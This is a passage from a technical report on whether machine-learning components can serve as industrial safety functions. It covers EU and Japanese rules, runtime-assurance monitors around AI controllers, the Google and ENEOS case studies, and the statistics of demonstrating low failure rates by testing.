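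Supporters can also point out that conventional safety software has a similar weakness. Its faults are systematic, so engineers usually justify a SIL by the methods they used to avoid and find faults rather than by a measured failure rate. However, BIS's text refers to a robust body of knowledge about avoiding systematic failures in ordinary software, while developers of learned components have much less experience to show which methods work. The specification of these components is also largely implicit in the data.

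The safety argument therefore has to rely more on testing the finished network, and whether tests can demonstrate a very low failure rate is a separate statistical question. The vehicle may collide in up to one mission in ten, whereas a shutdown that is the reactor's only barrier may fail in at most one demand in 10,000. An assurance case of this kind could plausibly support a PFD of 0.1 for a detector backed by other barriers. Neither AMLAS-RL nor TR 5469 provides the evidence that a sole safety control would need.

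Maintenance also makes certification harder. Belliardi notes that engineers may be unable to patch one part of a learned system and have to retrain the whole model on new data instead. The retrained model is a new component, so old test results no longer show how it behaves. A plant that changes its recipes every year might have to repeat much of the verification each time.

### What European and Japanese rules allow

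European law permits learned safety components. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive from 20 January 2027. Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. Manufacturers must have an independent body assess these components instead of certifying them themselves. The same applies to a self-evolving safety system built into a machine, though the independent assessment then covers only that system.

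The regulation also prohibits self-evolving control systems from making a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it requires that people be able to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and these records must remain available for a year. The regulation sets no maximum PFD.

The term "self-evolving" is hard to reconcile with TR 5469, which would exclude a component that is still learning from any safety function. A network frozen before delivery has learned its behaviour but no longer evolves, so manufacturers and assessors could disagree about whether it belongs on the list. The answer matters commercially because it may determine whether a manufacturer needs an independent assessment.

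Until July 2026, makers of such machines also expected to face the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's annex where most of the high-risk rules do not apply directly. In the recitals, the EU gives possible overlaps between the two laws as the reason. The change was contentious for a long time, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from a German body that deals with standards for workplace safety.

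The requirements are supposed to return through the Machinery Regulation, to which the European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI that reflect those of the AI Act. These must apply by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* refers to the AI Act's provisions on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness, record-keeping and incident reporting. According to a European Parliament summary, the amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component to AI systems likely to harm people's health and safety or property. A learned component that is a machine's only protection would still qualify.

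From January 2027, independent bodies will assess self-evolving safety components against the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements, but the detailed AI requirements may not apply until about 18 months later, in August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the requirements for high-risk AI. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that the Machinery Regulation had no harmonised standards on AI yet, so the first assessors may have to judge neural networks with little agreed technical guidance.

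The Machinery Regulation deals with machines, so it is more relevant to a robot cell than to the example reactor. For process plants, Japan's ministries for industry and labour and its fire agency issued the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* in 2020. Under the guidelines, engineers start with what the whole system must achieve in use, then work out what the learned component must deliver, and then what quality its data and training need. AMLAS follows a similar order, and both help plant owners and AI suppliers agree on evidence. The guidelines do not give legal approval to any particular safety function.

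### What a certificate covers

A certificate can cover a company, a piece of hardware or a complete safety function. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) examines certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Such a certificate shows that the organisation has a documented and audited process for handling AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe, so a certified supplier could still sell a detector that misses half of all cooling failures.

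A product certificate is more relevant, but it may not cover the learned part. For example, a camera might stop a machine when a neural network recognises a person. An assessor could certify the processor and the circuit that cuts the power to SIL 2 without judging how often the network misses someone. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 leaves room for this, because its scope mentions only the hardware for class III software. A buyer who sees "SIL 2" and "AI" on the same data sheet could easily assume that the rating covers the network, even though nobody has assessed the network's reliability.

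One way to read such a certificate is to check whether its claim would still hold without the learned component. If a conventional distance sensor in the same device would stop the machine anyway, the certificate provides little evidence about AI as a safety function. If the claim depends on the network, the buyer needs to know which hazard it covers, what level of reliability the assessor accepted for the network itself, and under which lighting, temperatures and other conditions the tests took place. The certificate does not support using the device outside those conditions.

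## The case for AI control inside conventionally enforced limits

Some engineers take a position between banning AI from safety functions and certifying it. They let the AI system run the process but treat it as untrusted, and use a simple mechanism to enforce the limits so that the plant stays safe whatever the AI does. A buyer would then not need to know whether a certificate covers a neural network. Koelemij could accept this in a plant with a separate shutdown system, provided operators can still override the AI. It is harder to justify in a plant without one, because the device that supervises the AI system becomes the protection.

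### Safe AI and safe use of AI

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, distinguish two goals. Safe AI means the AI system itself is trustworthy, so its developers need evidence about that system. Safe use of AI means the plant stays safe even if the AI system fails, so the evidence concerns the equipment around the AI system.

Winther and Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance that an AI system is safe, so developers have to choose a type of model they can analyse, restrict how it learns, or filter its output. In their view, each choice makes the system less capable, and capability was the reason for using it. Owners usually want AI for something other than safety, such as saving energy, so it seldom needs to be the part that prevents accidents.

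Winther and Fredriksen prefer to add the AI system to a plant that already has an ordinary controller and an independent shutdown system. Engineers also add a monitor, which selects either the AI system or the old controller to act in each control cycle. If the process still heads for a limit, the shutdown system stops it as before. They therefore regard the AI system's mistakes as mainly a reliability problem, since a bad command results in lost production.

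This is slightly too generous. The shutdown system can fail too, so when the AI controller causes extra demands on it, the accident rate still rises. The safety case has to include evidence that the monitor keeps demands near their old rate.

Winther and Fredriksen would also let the AI system keep learning while it runs the plant, because the monitor does not rely on assumptions about the system's internals. TR 5469 allows this only for AI that has no effect on the safety function, and an AI controller that changes the rate of demands on that function does affect it.

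Winther and Fredriksen also consider a plant where the ordinary controller was the only thing keeping the process safe. After the upgrade, the monitor and the old controller must keep it safe together. Engineers must show that the monitor hands over control before the process becomes unsafe, that the old controller can keep it safe from then on, and that neither the AI system nor the monitor can stop the old controller from working. Winther and Fredriksen consider this viable in many situations, provided the process changes slowly enough.

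This design sets a strict reliability target for the reactor. If the AI controller's mistakes doubled the demands to 0.2 a year and there were no operator, relief valve or separate shutdown, the monitor and the old controller could fail on no more than one demand in 20,000, which is in the SIL 4 band. They could not meet that target if both ran in the ordinary control system, because IEC 61511 caps the credit given to such systems. Supervising the AI system means that simpler equipment has to be proven reliable instead, but the target is just as strict.

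### How runtime assurance works

Engineers call this kind of supervision runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) traces to Seto and Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally designed to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while the equipment was running. The new, untrusted controller can be a neural network.

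The architecture has three parts: the AI controller, a trusted monitor and a fallback controller that is simple enough to verify. In the reactor, the fallback might start a standby cooling pump and reduce the feed according to fixed rules. One control cycle would run as follows:

1. The AI controller reads the sensors and chooses a command, such as reducing the cooling water to save energy.
2. The monitor reads the temperature and calculates the worst state the reactor could reach before the fallback takes effect.
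3. If that state is within the safe limits, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If it is not, the monitor disconnects the AI controller and gives the fallback control of the pump and valves.
5. The fallback cools the reactor, and the AI controller gets control back only when there is a comfortable margin or an operator allows it.

This approach depends on the calculation in the second step. The fallback needs time to work, so the monitor has to switch to it before the reactor reaches its limit, while recovery is still possible. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than verifying the whole controller.

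Unlike a trip, a fallback can keep the plant running. The reactor may make less product for an hour, but it doesn't have to stop and restart.

### Switching at 88 °C

Suppose the fallback takes three minutes to stop the temperature rising, and the sensor may be wrong by 1 °C. At the fastest heating rate of 2 °C a minute, the reactor warms by 6 °C while the fallback takes effect. The monitor therefore has to switch at

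95 − (2 × 3) − 1 = 88 °C.

If the sensor reads 1 °C too low, the reactor is really at 89 °C when the monitor switches, and it peaks at exactly 95 °C. A cautious engineer would add a further margin.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor checks the temperature continuously. If it checked once a minute, the reactor could warm by another 2 °C between checks, so the switching temperature would have to be 86 °C. With a check every five minutes, it would have to be 78 °C, below the reactor's normal 80 °C, and the AI would never control the reactor.

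Switching to the fallback at 88 °C suits a reactor without a separate shutdown. If the reactor still has its trip at 90 °C, the fastest heating would set off the trip within a minute of the switch, long before the fallback could help. To avoid that, the monitor would have to switch at 83 °C, even if the trip's sensor were perfect. The monitor's purpose would then be to keep production running, since the trip would protect people.

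### Slowing the approach to a limit

The monitor can correct the AI controller's individual commands, more strictly as the reactor gets closer to its limit, instead of leaving the controller alone until 88 °C and then removing it completely. A control barrier function is a mathematical rule for doing this. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, includes it among the formal ways to bound what a system can do.

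Let *x* be the state of the process and *h(x)* its safety margin, which is positive inside the limits, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For every state within the limits, there must be an available command that satisfies

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* *h(x)*,

where *α* is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. In words, the margin may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left. At the limit it may not shrink at all, so a process that starts inside the limits and obeys the rule never crosses them.

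For the reactor, the margin is 95 °C minus the temperature, so the rule limits how fast the reactor may warm. With *α* set at 0.2 per minute, the limits are:

| Temperature | Fastest permitted warming |
|---|---|
| 80 °C | 3 °C a minute |
| 85 °C | 2 °C a minute |
| 90 °C | 1 °C a minute |
| 95 °C | None |

If the AI controller chose a command that would warm the reactor by 1.5 °C a minute, the monitor would allow it if the reactor was at 85 °C. At 90 °C, the monitor would replace it with the nearest command that keeps the warming to 1 °C a minute.

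This simple version assumes that a command changes the heating rate immediately. The reactor responds only after three minutes, so engineers would have to apply the rule to the temperature predicted three minutes ahead, with an allowance for sensor error. The rule also guarantees nothing if no suitable command exists, such as after a total loss of cooling, when no position of the cooling valve would slow the heating.

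### Google's data-centre cooling

Google has used AI inside fixed limits to cool its data centres. Its first system, in 2016, recommended settings for operators to apply by hand. The operators found this too much work and asked for automation. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that controlled the cooling directly.

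Every five minutes, the AI system took readings from thousands of sensors, used neural networks to predict how different actions would affect energy use, and sent the best permitted action to the data centre. In winter, it learned to produce colder water than usual, which surprised the operators.

Google lists eight safety mechanisms. The AI system estimated its own uncertainty and discarded low-confidence actions. The remaining actions had to satisfy constraints written by the operators, and the local control system then checked them against its own constraints. Google also monitored the system continuously and kept the cloud software in constant communication with the equipment. If the AI system violated a constraint, control moved automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes. The older rule-based controls remained as a backup, and operators could take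 over at any time.

Gamble and Gao report that energy savings rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent after nine months. Google had confined the AI system to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

Independent evidence for the savings is weaker. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls Google's 2016 figure, a cut of up to 40 per cent in cooling energy, the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such figures are not always comparable. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes criticism that the 2016 claim lacked peer review and could not be reproduced. It considers another result from Google's data centres, a 17.9 per cent cost reduction from model predictive control, much better documented. Model predictive control repeatedly plans ahead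 using a model of the process.

The controller's status in 2026 is unclear. Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues (2026) discuss the efficiency and cooling of Google's data centres in *AI’s Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* but don't mention the controller. It is also absent from Google's current web page about its data centres, *Driving sustainable innovation for society*.

### The distillation column at ENEOS Materials

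Closer evidence comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber. One of the plant's distillation columns purifies butadiene, a raw material. Operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The plant had tried and failed to automate those valves with conventional controls, according to *"A world's first" is now routine*, an account by Yokogawa, the control-systems company that supplied the AI.

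The AI system learned by trial and error on a simulator of the plant. For the next six months, it recommended valve settings, and operators decided whether to enter them. Engineers let it move the two valves itself only after those six months.

According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, fixed rules limited the AI system's commands, and the plant's existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems remained active. Operators could stop the AI system and return to conventional control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that the AI model "was never the only safety barrier".

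In early 2022 the AI system ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or a substandard product. Yokogawa (2023) announced the system's formal adoption after almost a year of testing, during which outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C and the column used 40 per cent less steam than under manual control. According to Sakura, by Yokogawa's 2026 user conference the system had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage of the conference, and all the published results come from the two companies.

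Yokogawa reported in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, but later described a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown. If the model had been a certified safety function, a new version would have needed new evidence. Because the interlocks enforced fixed limits independently of the model, ENEOS Materials could replace the model without reopening the interlocks' safety case.

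Both deployments show that AI can control real equipment well within fixed limits. They provide much less evidence that the limits would stop a bad controller, because the published accounts do not report how often a limit, interlock or fallback had to intervene. The stakes also differ from those of the example reactor, because poor cooling in a data centre mainly threatens equipment and service, and ENEOS Materials already had its safety systems in place.

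### When the monitor or the fallback is wrong

The monitor's calculation depends on an accurate model of the process. The reactor's maximum heating rate of 2 °C a minute assumes a cooling failure during normal operation, but an AI controller that could also increase the feed might cause faster heating. At 3 °C a minute, a monitor that switched at 88 °C would let the reactor reach 98 °C. Engineers can physically restrict the AI controller, for example with a stop that prevents the feed valve from opening too far. They can then calculate the worst case from the equipment, without predicting the AI controller's behaviour.

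False readings are harder to deal with. If the temperature sensor read 5 °C too low, the monitor would switch at a true temperature of 93 °C, and the reactor would peak at 99 °C. Some earlier research covers monitors that make random errors of a known kind, but *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* reports no earlier work on attackers who falsify the inputs of a monitor in this architecture. The usual remedy is to give the monitor its own sensor, but this helps only if the same fault or attack cannot affect both sensors.

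The fallback may also be unable to recover the process. Suppose the AI controller increases production until the cooling valve is almost fully open. The temperature is still 80 °C, but the reactor has no spare cooling left. A monitor that checks only temperature would not detect this, so the monitor must also ensure that enough cooling stays in reserve. Winther and Fredriksen add that an old controller's good record in normal operation is not enough to justify relying on it as a fallback, because it now takes over only when the process is close to danger.

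At ENEOS Materials, the fallback is conventional control, under which people used to adjust the two valves by hand. The column needs attention every 15 minutes, so they have time to do this, but they may lose the skill after years without practice. Yokogawa quotes the plant's staff as rating the AI system's reliability at 100 per cent. Such confidence could eventually make the other barriers seem unnecessary.

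### The cost of a safety margin

The monitor also keeps the AI controller away from conditions that might be safe and profitable. If the reactor made more product at 90 °C, an AI controller that had to hand over control at 88 °C could never operate there. Winther and Fredriksen point out that a monitor checking each command rejects anything it can't recognise as acceptable, even if the command is better than a conventional controller's. They prefer to monitor the state of the process, which lets the AI system act freely until intervention is necessary.

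*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes different drawbacks for two designs. Filters that correct individual commands can make the controls chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth, which would wear out a plant's valves. Simplex avoids this, but it restricts the AI controller to states from which engineers have proved that the fallback can recover. If the proof is conservative, the permitted range is small.

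Jäger and colleagues try to enlarge the range by using several fallback controllers. Their monitor calculates which states are recoverable under current conditions and can switch between fallbacks during a recovery. The system kept a learned controller safe in path-following tests for mobile robots, including tests with deliberately introduced faults. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the safe controller passes limited information to the neural one to avoid unnecessary switches. Both methods recover some performance but add connections or logic that engineers have to verify, which weakens the main reason to trust the monitor, its simplicity.

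### When the monitor is learned

A fixed rule can protect the reactor because a thermometer measures the hazard. Other hazards are harder to measure. If a machine must stop when a person is in danger, and its monitor relies on a neural network to recognise people in camera images, the network is again the safety control. It therefore needs its own evidence of reliability, even if it is called a monitor.

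A system with otherwise fixed limits can also include a learned check. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials that DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane ran at a university and a mixed-use building. The AI system, which used an algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres, adjusted temperature and flow settings and switched equipment on and off. It cut energy use by about 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other.

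The system had to obey 59 constraints on its commands and 24 on their consequences. It could guarantee that it met the constraints on commands by discarding any command outside the permitted range. It relied on neural networks to predict the consequences, such as a temperature several minutes later, so a harmful command could pass the check if the predictions were wrong.

The developers found a fault of this kind. In the historical data, the older controller had often given the same commands, so models trained on those data often ignored the commands and predicted from the building's current state alone. Such a model could predict the same outcome for a safe command and a dangerous one. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the fault, because the predictions fitted the old data well. The developers found it by changing the commands and checking whether the predictions changed as an engineer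 would expect.

The trials allowed a few violations of the constraints on consequences. The building's own control system also ran safety checks and could change a command before it reached the equipment. This suggests that a learned monitor could reasonably be used to reject bad commands early, with a fixed limit as a backup. For a camera that looks for people, the fixed limit might be a distance sensor that stops the machine when anything comes too close. The machine would stop more often than necessary, but nobody's safety would depend on whether the network recognised a person.

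## Whether an AI component's failure rate can be demonstrated

Without that distance sensor, a machine that stops only when a neural network recognises a person is no safer than the network is reliable. Its owner needs to know how often the network misses someone. The owner of the example reactor needs to know whether a learned shutdown has the PFD of 0.0001 that a sole barrier must have. The arithmetic for estimating these failure rates from tests is short and uncontroversial, but engineers disagree about whether test conditions can resemble those in the plant closely enough for it to apply.

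### Wear, faults and learned errors

Engineers estimate a valve's failure rate by counting failures among similar valves. Among thousands of them, the share that sticks each year is fairly steady, so past records are a reasonable guide to how likely the next valve is to stick, even though nobody can predict when a particular valve will.

Software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that its faults are present from the first day. A faulty program fails whenever it receives an input that triggers a fault. These failures are systematic, but they look random from outside because the plant supplies inputs in an unpredictable order. A program can therefore have a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the share of real demands that trigger one of its faults.

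According to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), safety standards set probability targets only for the safety function as a whole, with none for its software. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, find this odd, because a function cannot reach its safety integrity level (SIL) unless its software is reliable enough. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

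A learned component's errors don't fit well into either category, random hardware faults or systematic software faults. The component doesn't wear out, and once its parameters are fixed it can be as deterministic as other software. But its developers can't find its faults one by one and remove them. They expect it to be wrong on some share of new inputs, and they measure that share. Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021), in *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence*, conclude that for most machine learning, engineers can no longer attribute random faults only to hardware and systematic faults only to software. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) suggests counting an AI system's errors toward the failure rate that a safety function is allowed for random hardware failures.

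*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) points out that methods built for random breakdowns cannot uncover the design flaws behind systematic failures. This is a reason not to use a failure rate as the only evidence. An owner can still use the rate to estimate how much risk to expect, even if it doesn't show a developer what to fix, and the reactor's risk calculation requires it.

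### Counting failure-free tests

Suppose a shutdown has a PFD of *p*. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the PFD is below *p*, testers need a series so long that a shutdown no better than *p* would get through it at most 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

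For small values of *p*, this is close to 3 divided by *p*. The table applies it to the reactor.

| Barriers besides the AI shutdown | PFD the AI needs | Failure-free tests |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and relief valve | 0.1 | 29 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | 299 |
| Operator | 0.001 | 2,995 |
| None | 0.0001 | 29,956 |

Ladkin and Littlewood give the same figures in rounded form, and about 46,000 tests for 99 per cent confidence in a PFD of 0.0001.

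If the system fails once during testing, the 95 per cent claim for 0.0001 requires about 47,400 tests instead of 30,000. Even a shutdown system with a true PFD of 0.00001, ten times better than the reactor requires, would fail at least once in about a quarter of 30,000-test series.

For functions that work continuously, testers count hours of operation. Demonstrating a limit of 0.0000001 dangerous failures an hour takes about 30 million failure-free hours, or 3,400 years on one machine. The AI system that both controls and protects the reactor may cause at most 0.00001 accidents a year by its own errors, and demonstrating that would take 300,000 years without such an accident.

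Two papers published in 1993 concluded that testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing for a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found that if a program has run for some time without failing, an observer with no other evidence should give it an even chance of running for the same time again. A thousand failure-free hours therefore support a forecast of roughly another thousand, far short of the billion hours that some aircraft systems need.

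Industrial targets are often much milder than these. A team could stage 29 or even 299 cooling failures on a pilot plant, which is enough to demonstrate most targets for an AI shutdown system backed by a relief valve. Without other barriers, the AI system has to meet a much stricter target, and demonstrating that takes many more tests.

### Tests that resemble real demands

According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the formula is valid only under four conditions. The test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in future use, not just a similar one. Each result must be independent of the others, the probability of failure must stay constant, and the testers must notice every failure.

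The reactor loses its cooling once in ten years, so 30,000 real demands would take 300,000 years. Testers therefore have to invent most of the cases and guess how common each type is. Suppose one real cooling failure in a hundred is a slow blockage during start-up, the test set contains no such case, and the detector misses all of them. The detector could pass all 30,000 tests and still have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of at least 0.01, a hundred times worse than the tests seem to show. Another million tests from the same set would not reveal the problem.

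Ordinary operating data are plentiful, but they provide almost no evidence of how a detector will respond when, for example, the cooling fails. If a detector correctly stays silent through ten million normal readings, this shows only that it seldom shuts down the plant unnecessarily.

Some conditions are so constant that nobody thinks to vary them. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. It had previously run only with a good signal, so no amount of that running could have exposed the dependency.

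### Frames and people

The assumption that errors are independent fails most easily with cameras, and two detectors with the same accuracy per frame can then have very different failure rates. Suppose a detector misses a person in 1 per cent of frames, each person is in view for ten frames, and the machine stops if the detector finds the person in any of them. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing someone in all ten frames is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If they are fully correlated, a detector that misses a person in one frame misses them in all ten, and the machine fails to stop for one person in a hundred.

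Real detectors fall somewhere between fully independent and fully correlated misses, and a little correlation accounts for most of the PFD. Suppose one person in a thousand wears clothing that the network never recognises, and the remaining misses are independent. The network still misses about 1 per cent of frames, but its PFD is 0.001, nearly all of it from people wearing that clothing.

Correlation between frames also reduces the number of independent tests. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 30,000 frames in about 17 minutes. If 50 people walked past in that time, the tester has closer to 50 independent tests than 30,000, and 50 successes support a PFD of only about 0.06. Tests should therefore be counted by demand, where one demand is one person's whole approach to the machine.

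*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) calculates how often a network may miss No Entry signs ahead of an aircraft on the ground. The network warns the pilot about these signs. It has 12 images in which to find each one, and the system confirms a sign when the network detects it in at least six. The safety assessment allows a missed confirmation in at most 2 of 10,000 cases. Assuming the images are independent, Pai calculates that the network may miss the sign in up to 12.4 per cent of them, and sets the limit at 10 per cent.

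The system's strict target becomes an easy one for the model only because the calculation assumes that misses on successive images are independent. If the misses were fully correlated, a network that met the 10 per cent requirement would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai accepts that successive images are correlated and therefore allows the calculation to set requirements but not to verify them. Testers have to check the finished system on realistic sequences. By the formula above, they would need about 15,000 approaches to a sign without a failure, however well the network scores on single images.

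Adding a second detector can reduce the testing needed if the two fail independently, but that independence is hard to demonstrate. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, judge that a single machine-learning channel cannot reach SIL 3 for detecting obstacles in front of freight trains. They propose two channels, either of which can report an obstacle, and a statistical test of whether the two are independent. Two independent detectors with a PFD of 0.01 each would have a combined PFD of 0.0001, and each would need only 299 tests. But testers need about 30,000 joint tests to confirm directly that the two fail together no more than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini had already found that measuring the dependence between two programs brings back the original problem of needing too many tests.

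### When the record expires

The formula applies to one fixed system, so the owner of a retrained detector has to run the 30,000 tests again unless they can show that the old results still apply. Even a small repair can invalidate the earlier results because it can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program.

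The probability of failure on demand can change even when the model does not, because plant conditions may drift from those in the test set. Omron's undated white paper, *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?*, makes this its main statistical objection to using AI for safety functions. Functional safety assumes a constant probability of failure in service, whereas a good test score for a learned model is "only a single sample at one point in time". Omron concludes that AI should for now stay in functions that don't affect safety.

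The white paper's case rests partly on treating AI systems as random, which is wrong for a frozen feedforward network. Its point about time is still valid, but it supports an expiry date better than a ban. Pai suggests stating how long engineers expect the inputs to remain stable and claiming a constant failure probability only for that period. The owner would then have to check that the inputs had stayed stable, and test again if they hadn't.

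### What prior evidence is worth

The formula does not account for what engineers knew before the first test. Bayesian methods include this knowledge by combining a prior belief about the PFD with the test results. In conservative Bayesian methods, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the calculation uses the worst-case prior consistent with them.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give a simple version. The assessor states a degree of confidence, before testing, that the PFD is no worse than some ambitious goal. For the reactor, let the goal be 0.00001, ten times better than the 0.0001 it needs. The method then gives these numbers for 95 per cent confidence in 0.0001:

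| Prior confidence that the PFD is 0.00001 or better | Failure-free tests |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 32,700 |
| 75 per cent | 20,500 |
| 90 per cent | 8,300 |
| 95 per cent | 0 |

Prior evidence can reduce the testing needed by a third or even three-quarters, but only if the assessor was already fairly sure before testing. In the last row, the tests contribute nothing.

Such confidence in a learned component is hard to justify. The usual justification is a good development process. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92 per cent. But a project counts as a success only if its product actually achieved the required reliability, and few developers of neural networks could show that even once for a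 probability of failure on demand of 0.00001.

Weak prior beliefs can increase the number of successful demands needed to support a reliability claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, start from the common assumption that every probability of failure on demand (PFD) between 0 and 1 is equally likely. On that assumption, 4,602 successes in a row give a 99 per cent chance that the next 46 demands will also succeed. They then keep only the probabilities that the assumption assigns to three broad ranges of PFD, and take the worst case consistent with them. With only that information, the same claim needs between 39,000 and 47,000 successes, depending on the ranges. One failure raises the total to between 52,000 and 63,000 demands. The first figure was lower mostly because it relied on the detailed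 shape of a prior that nobody had evidence for.

Salako and Zhao find that if an assessor suspects that test results may be correlated, a run of successes first raises confidence in the probability of failure on demand (PFD) and eventually lowers it. A very long perfect record starts to look like a sign that the tests were too easy or that the testers were overlooking failures.

If software is simple enough that the assessor gives real weight to its having no faults at all, further successes no longer reduce confidence in it. A short program that closes a valve at 90 °C might be that simple. Salako and Zhao don't expect software for autonomous vehicles to be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning, and the same reasoning applies to a neural network that monitors a reactor. This difference is a better reason to treat machine learning and conventional software differently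 than test counts alone, since testing can't demonstrate extreme reliability in conventional software either. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report in *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on* that the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had a required PFD of 10⁻⁹, which by the formula would take three billion tests to demonstrate.

Adding a simple program alongside a complex one can also reduce the testing needed to demonstrate a low failure rate. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a complex channel with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001 and a simple second channel with a one in a thousand chance of containing any fault. If causes that defeat both channels add 0.00001, the pair has a PFD of about 0.000011. Testing a single system to that level would take about 270,000 demands, whereas testing the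 complex channel takes about 3,000. This is by far the largest reduction in testing available, but it requires that the AI no longer be the only barrier.

### Simulated demands

Simulation does not reduce the number of tests, but it makes each one quicker. Butler and Finelli saw that it could help with systems that face rare demands. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could check even the billion-mission target in about 16 days. Butler and Finelli set such systems aside because their subject was fast real-time control, but a reactor shutdown system also faces rare demands. If every simulated cooling failure takes 7.5 minutes to play out in real time, 30,000 of them take 156 days on one test rig and about 16 days on ten.

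Computers are fast enough to run the tests needed to demonstrate a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and Strigini agreed in 2011 that faster computers had eased the statistical problem. They also denied ever having set a fixed limit on what tests can demonstrate, although others often attribute a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ to them. In their view, the doubt now lies in the test equipment and in the means of deciding which results count as failures.

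That doubt limits how confident an assessor can be in the claim. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the simulator omits a type of cooling failure that would defeat the detector. However many simulated failures the detector handles, the assessor cannot be more than about 90 per cent confident that its PFD is low enough. Raising that limit requires comparing the simulator with the real plant, which has few cooling failures.

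### Years in service

Operating records provide evidence without a simulator. Engineers call a component *proven in use* when its past service is good enough to justify a new application. Mass-produced machines accumulate operating hours quickly. For example, 10,000 identical robots each working 3,000 hours a year would together run for 30 million hours annually.

The hours count only if the software stays exactly the same, the conditions match those of the intended use, and somebody detects every failure. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* calls the guidance in IEC 61508 "all but inapplicable in most cases for software" because these conditions are so demanding. Failures are especially hard to detect when a robot fails to see a worker who then happens to step aside, because nothing in its log marks the event as a failure. If the logs record one such miss in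 ten, the fleet needs 300 million hours without a recorded failure instead of 30 million.

Matching the conditions can be even harder. Ladkin and Littlewood consider a client with detailed logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, nominally more than enough for SIL 3. They would not accept a SIL 3 claim based on these logs, because they see no practical way to show that future inputs will have the same distribution as the logged ones.

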